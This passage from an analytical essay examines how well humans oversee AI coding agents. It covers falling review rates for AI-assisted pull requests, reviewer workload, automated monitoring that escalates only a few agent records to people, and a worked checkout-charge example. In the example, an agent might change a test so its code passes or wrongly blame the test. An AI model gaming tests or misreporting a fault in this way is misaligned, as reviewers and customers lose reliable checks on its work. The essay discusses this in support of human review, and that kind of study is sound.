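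Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and 46% for other code. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones. These results are compatible, because a few long discussions can raise the average even if many pull requests get no comments.

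He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reassuring, but these measures capture a mistake only after someone notices it. He and colleagues warn that the measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

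The AI reviewers may have caught some mistakes that tired people would have missed. They would help less if they tended to overlook the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on how much developers could use it. Developers chose when to start. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about 46%, less than the doubling in the raw figures. Other companies may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

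People who do not write code can face the same pressure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. A company that wants more work from its agents therefore has an incentive to let them continue without approval.

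Anthropic uses software to select which records of agents' activity people review. According to Mint, one monitoring system flags about 100,000 records each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. This may be the only practical way to monitor so many agents, but reviewers won't see serious cases that the software misses.

### Approving finished work and doing it with advice

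In the delivery example, a programmer who writes the correction herself has to decide what should happen at exactly £50. A colleague who reviews the agent's pull request can approve it without considering that question, because the code looks sensible and the tests pass. If the agent changed the test, he has to notice the change and remember what the shop promised.

The programmer also learns about the surrounding code as she works. While looking for the delivery charge, she might find that the refunds page calculates it separately and makes the same mistake. The pull request shows only what the agent changed, so a reviewer cannot tell from it that the refunds page needs the same fix. The pull request can be accurate but incomplete, like the asylum summary that left out a threat.

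Advice can mislead the programmer too. If the assistant wrongly blames the test, she may change the test and leave customers paying £4. But she has to use the explanation to make the change, which gives her a chance to notice that the explanation conflicts with the shop's promise. A reviewer can approve a change without using the reasoning behind it.

Approval works well when a result is much easier to check than to produce. The reviewer could place trial orders for £49.99, £50 and £50.01 in a couple of minutes and be fairly sure that the checkout charges correctly. It would be harder for him to check whether a large change is secure, or whether other programmers will understand it next year.

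The programmer can delegate most of the work and still make the most important judgment, which is what counts as correct. She could write the test herself and forbid the agent to alter it. The reviewer could then concentrate on what the test does not cover, such as the refunds page. The programmer would still rely on the agent for anything that neither she nor the reviewer thought to check.

If a wrong charge reaches customers, the programmer is responsible for submitting the change, and the colleague for approving it without checking it properly. As with the asylum officials, managers share the blame if they left no time for checking. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output. They also recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.
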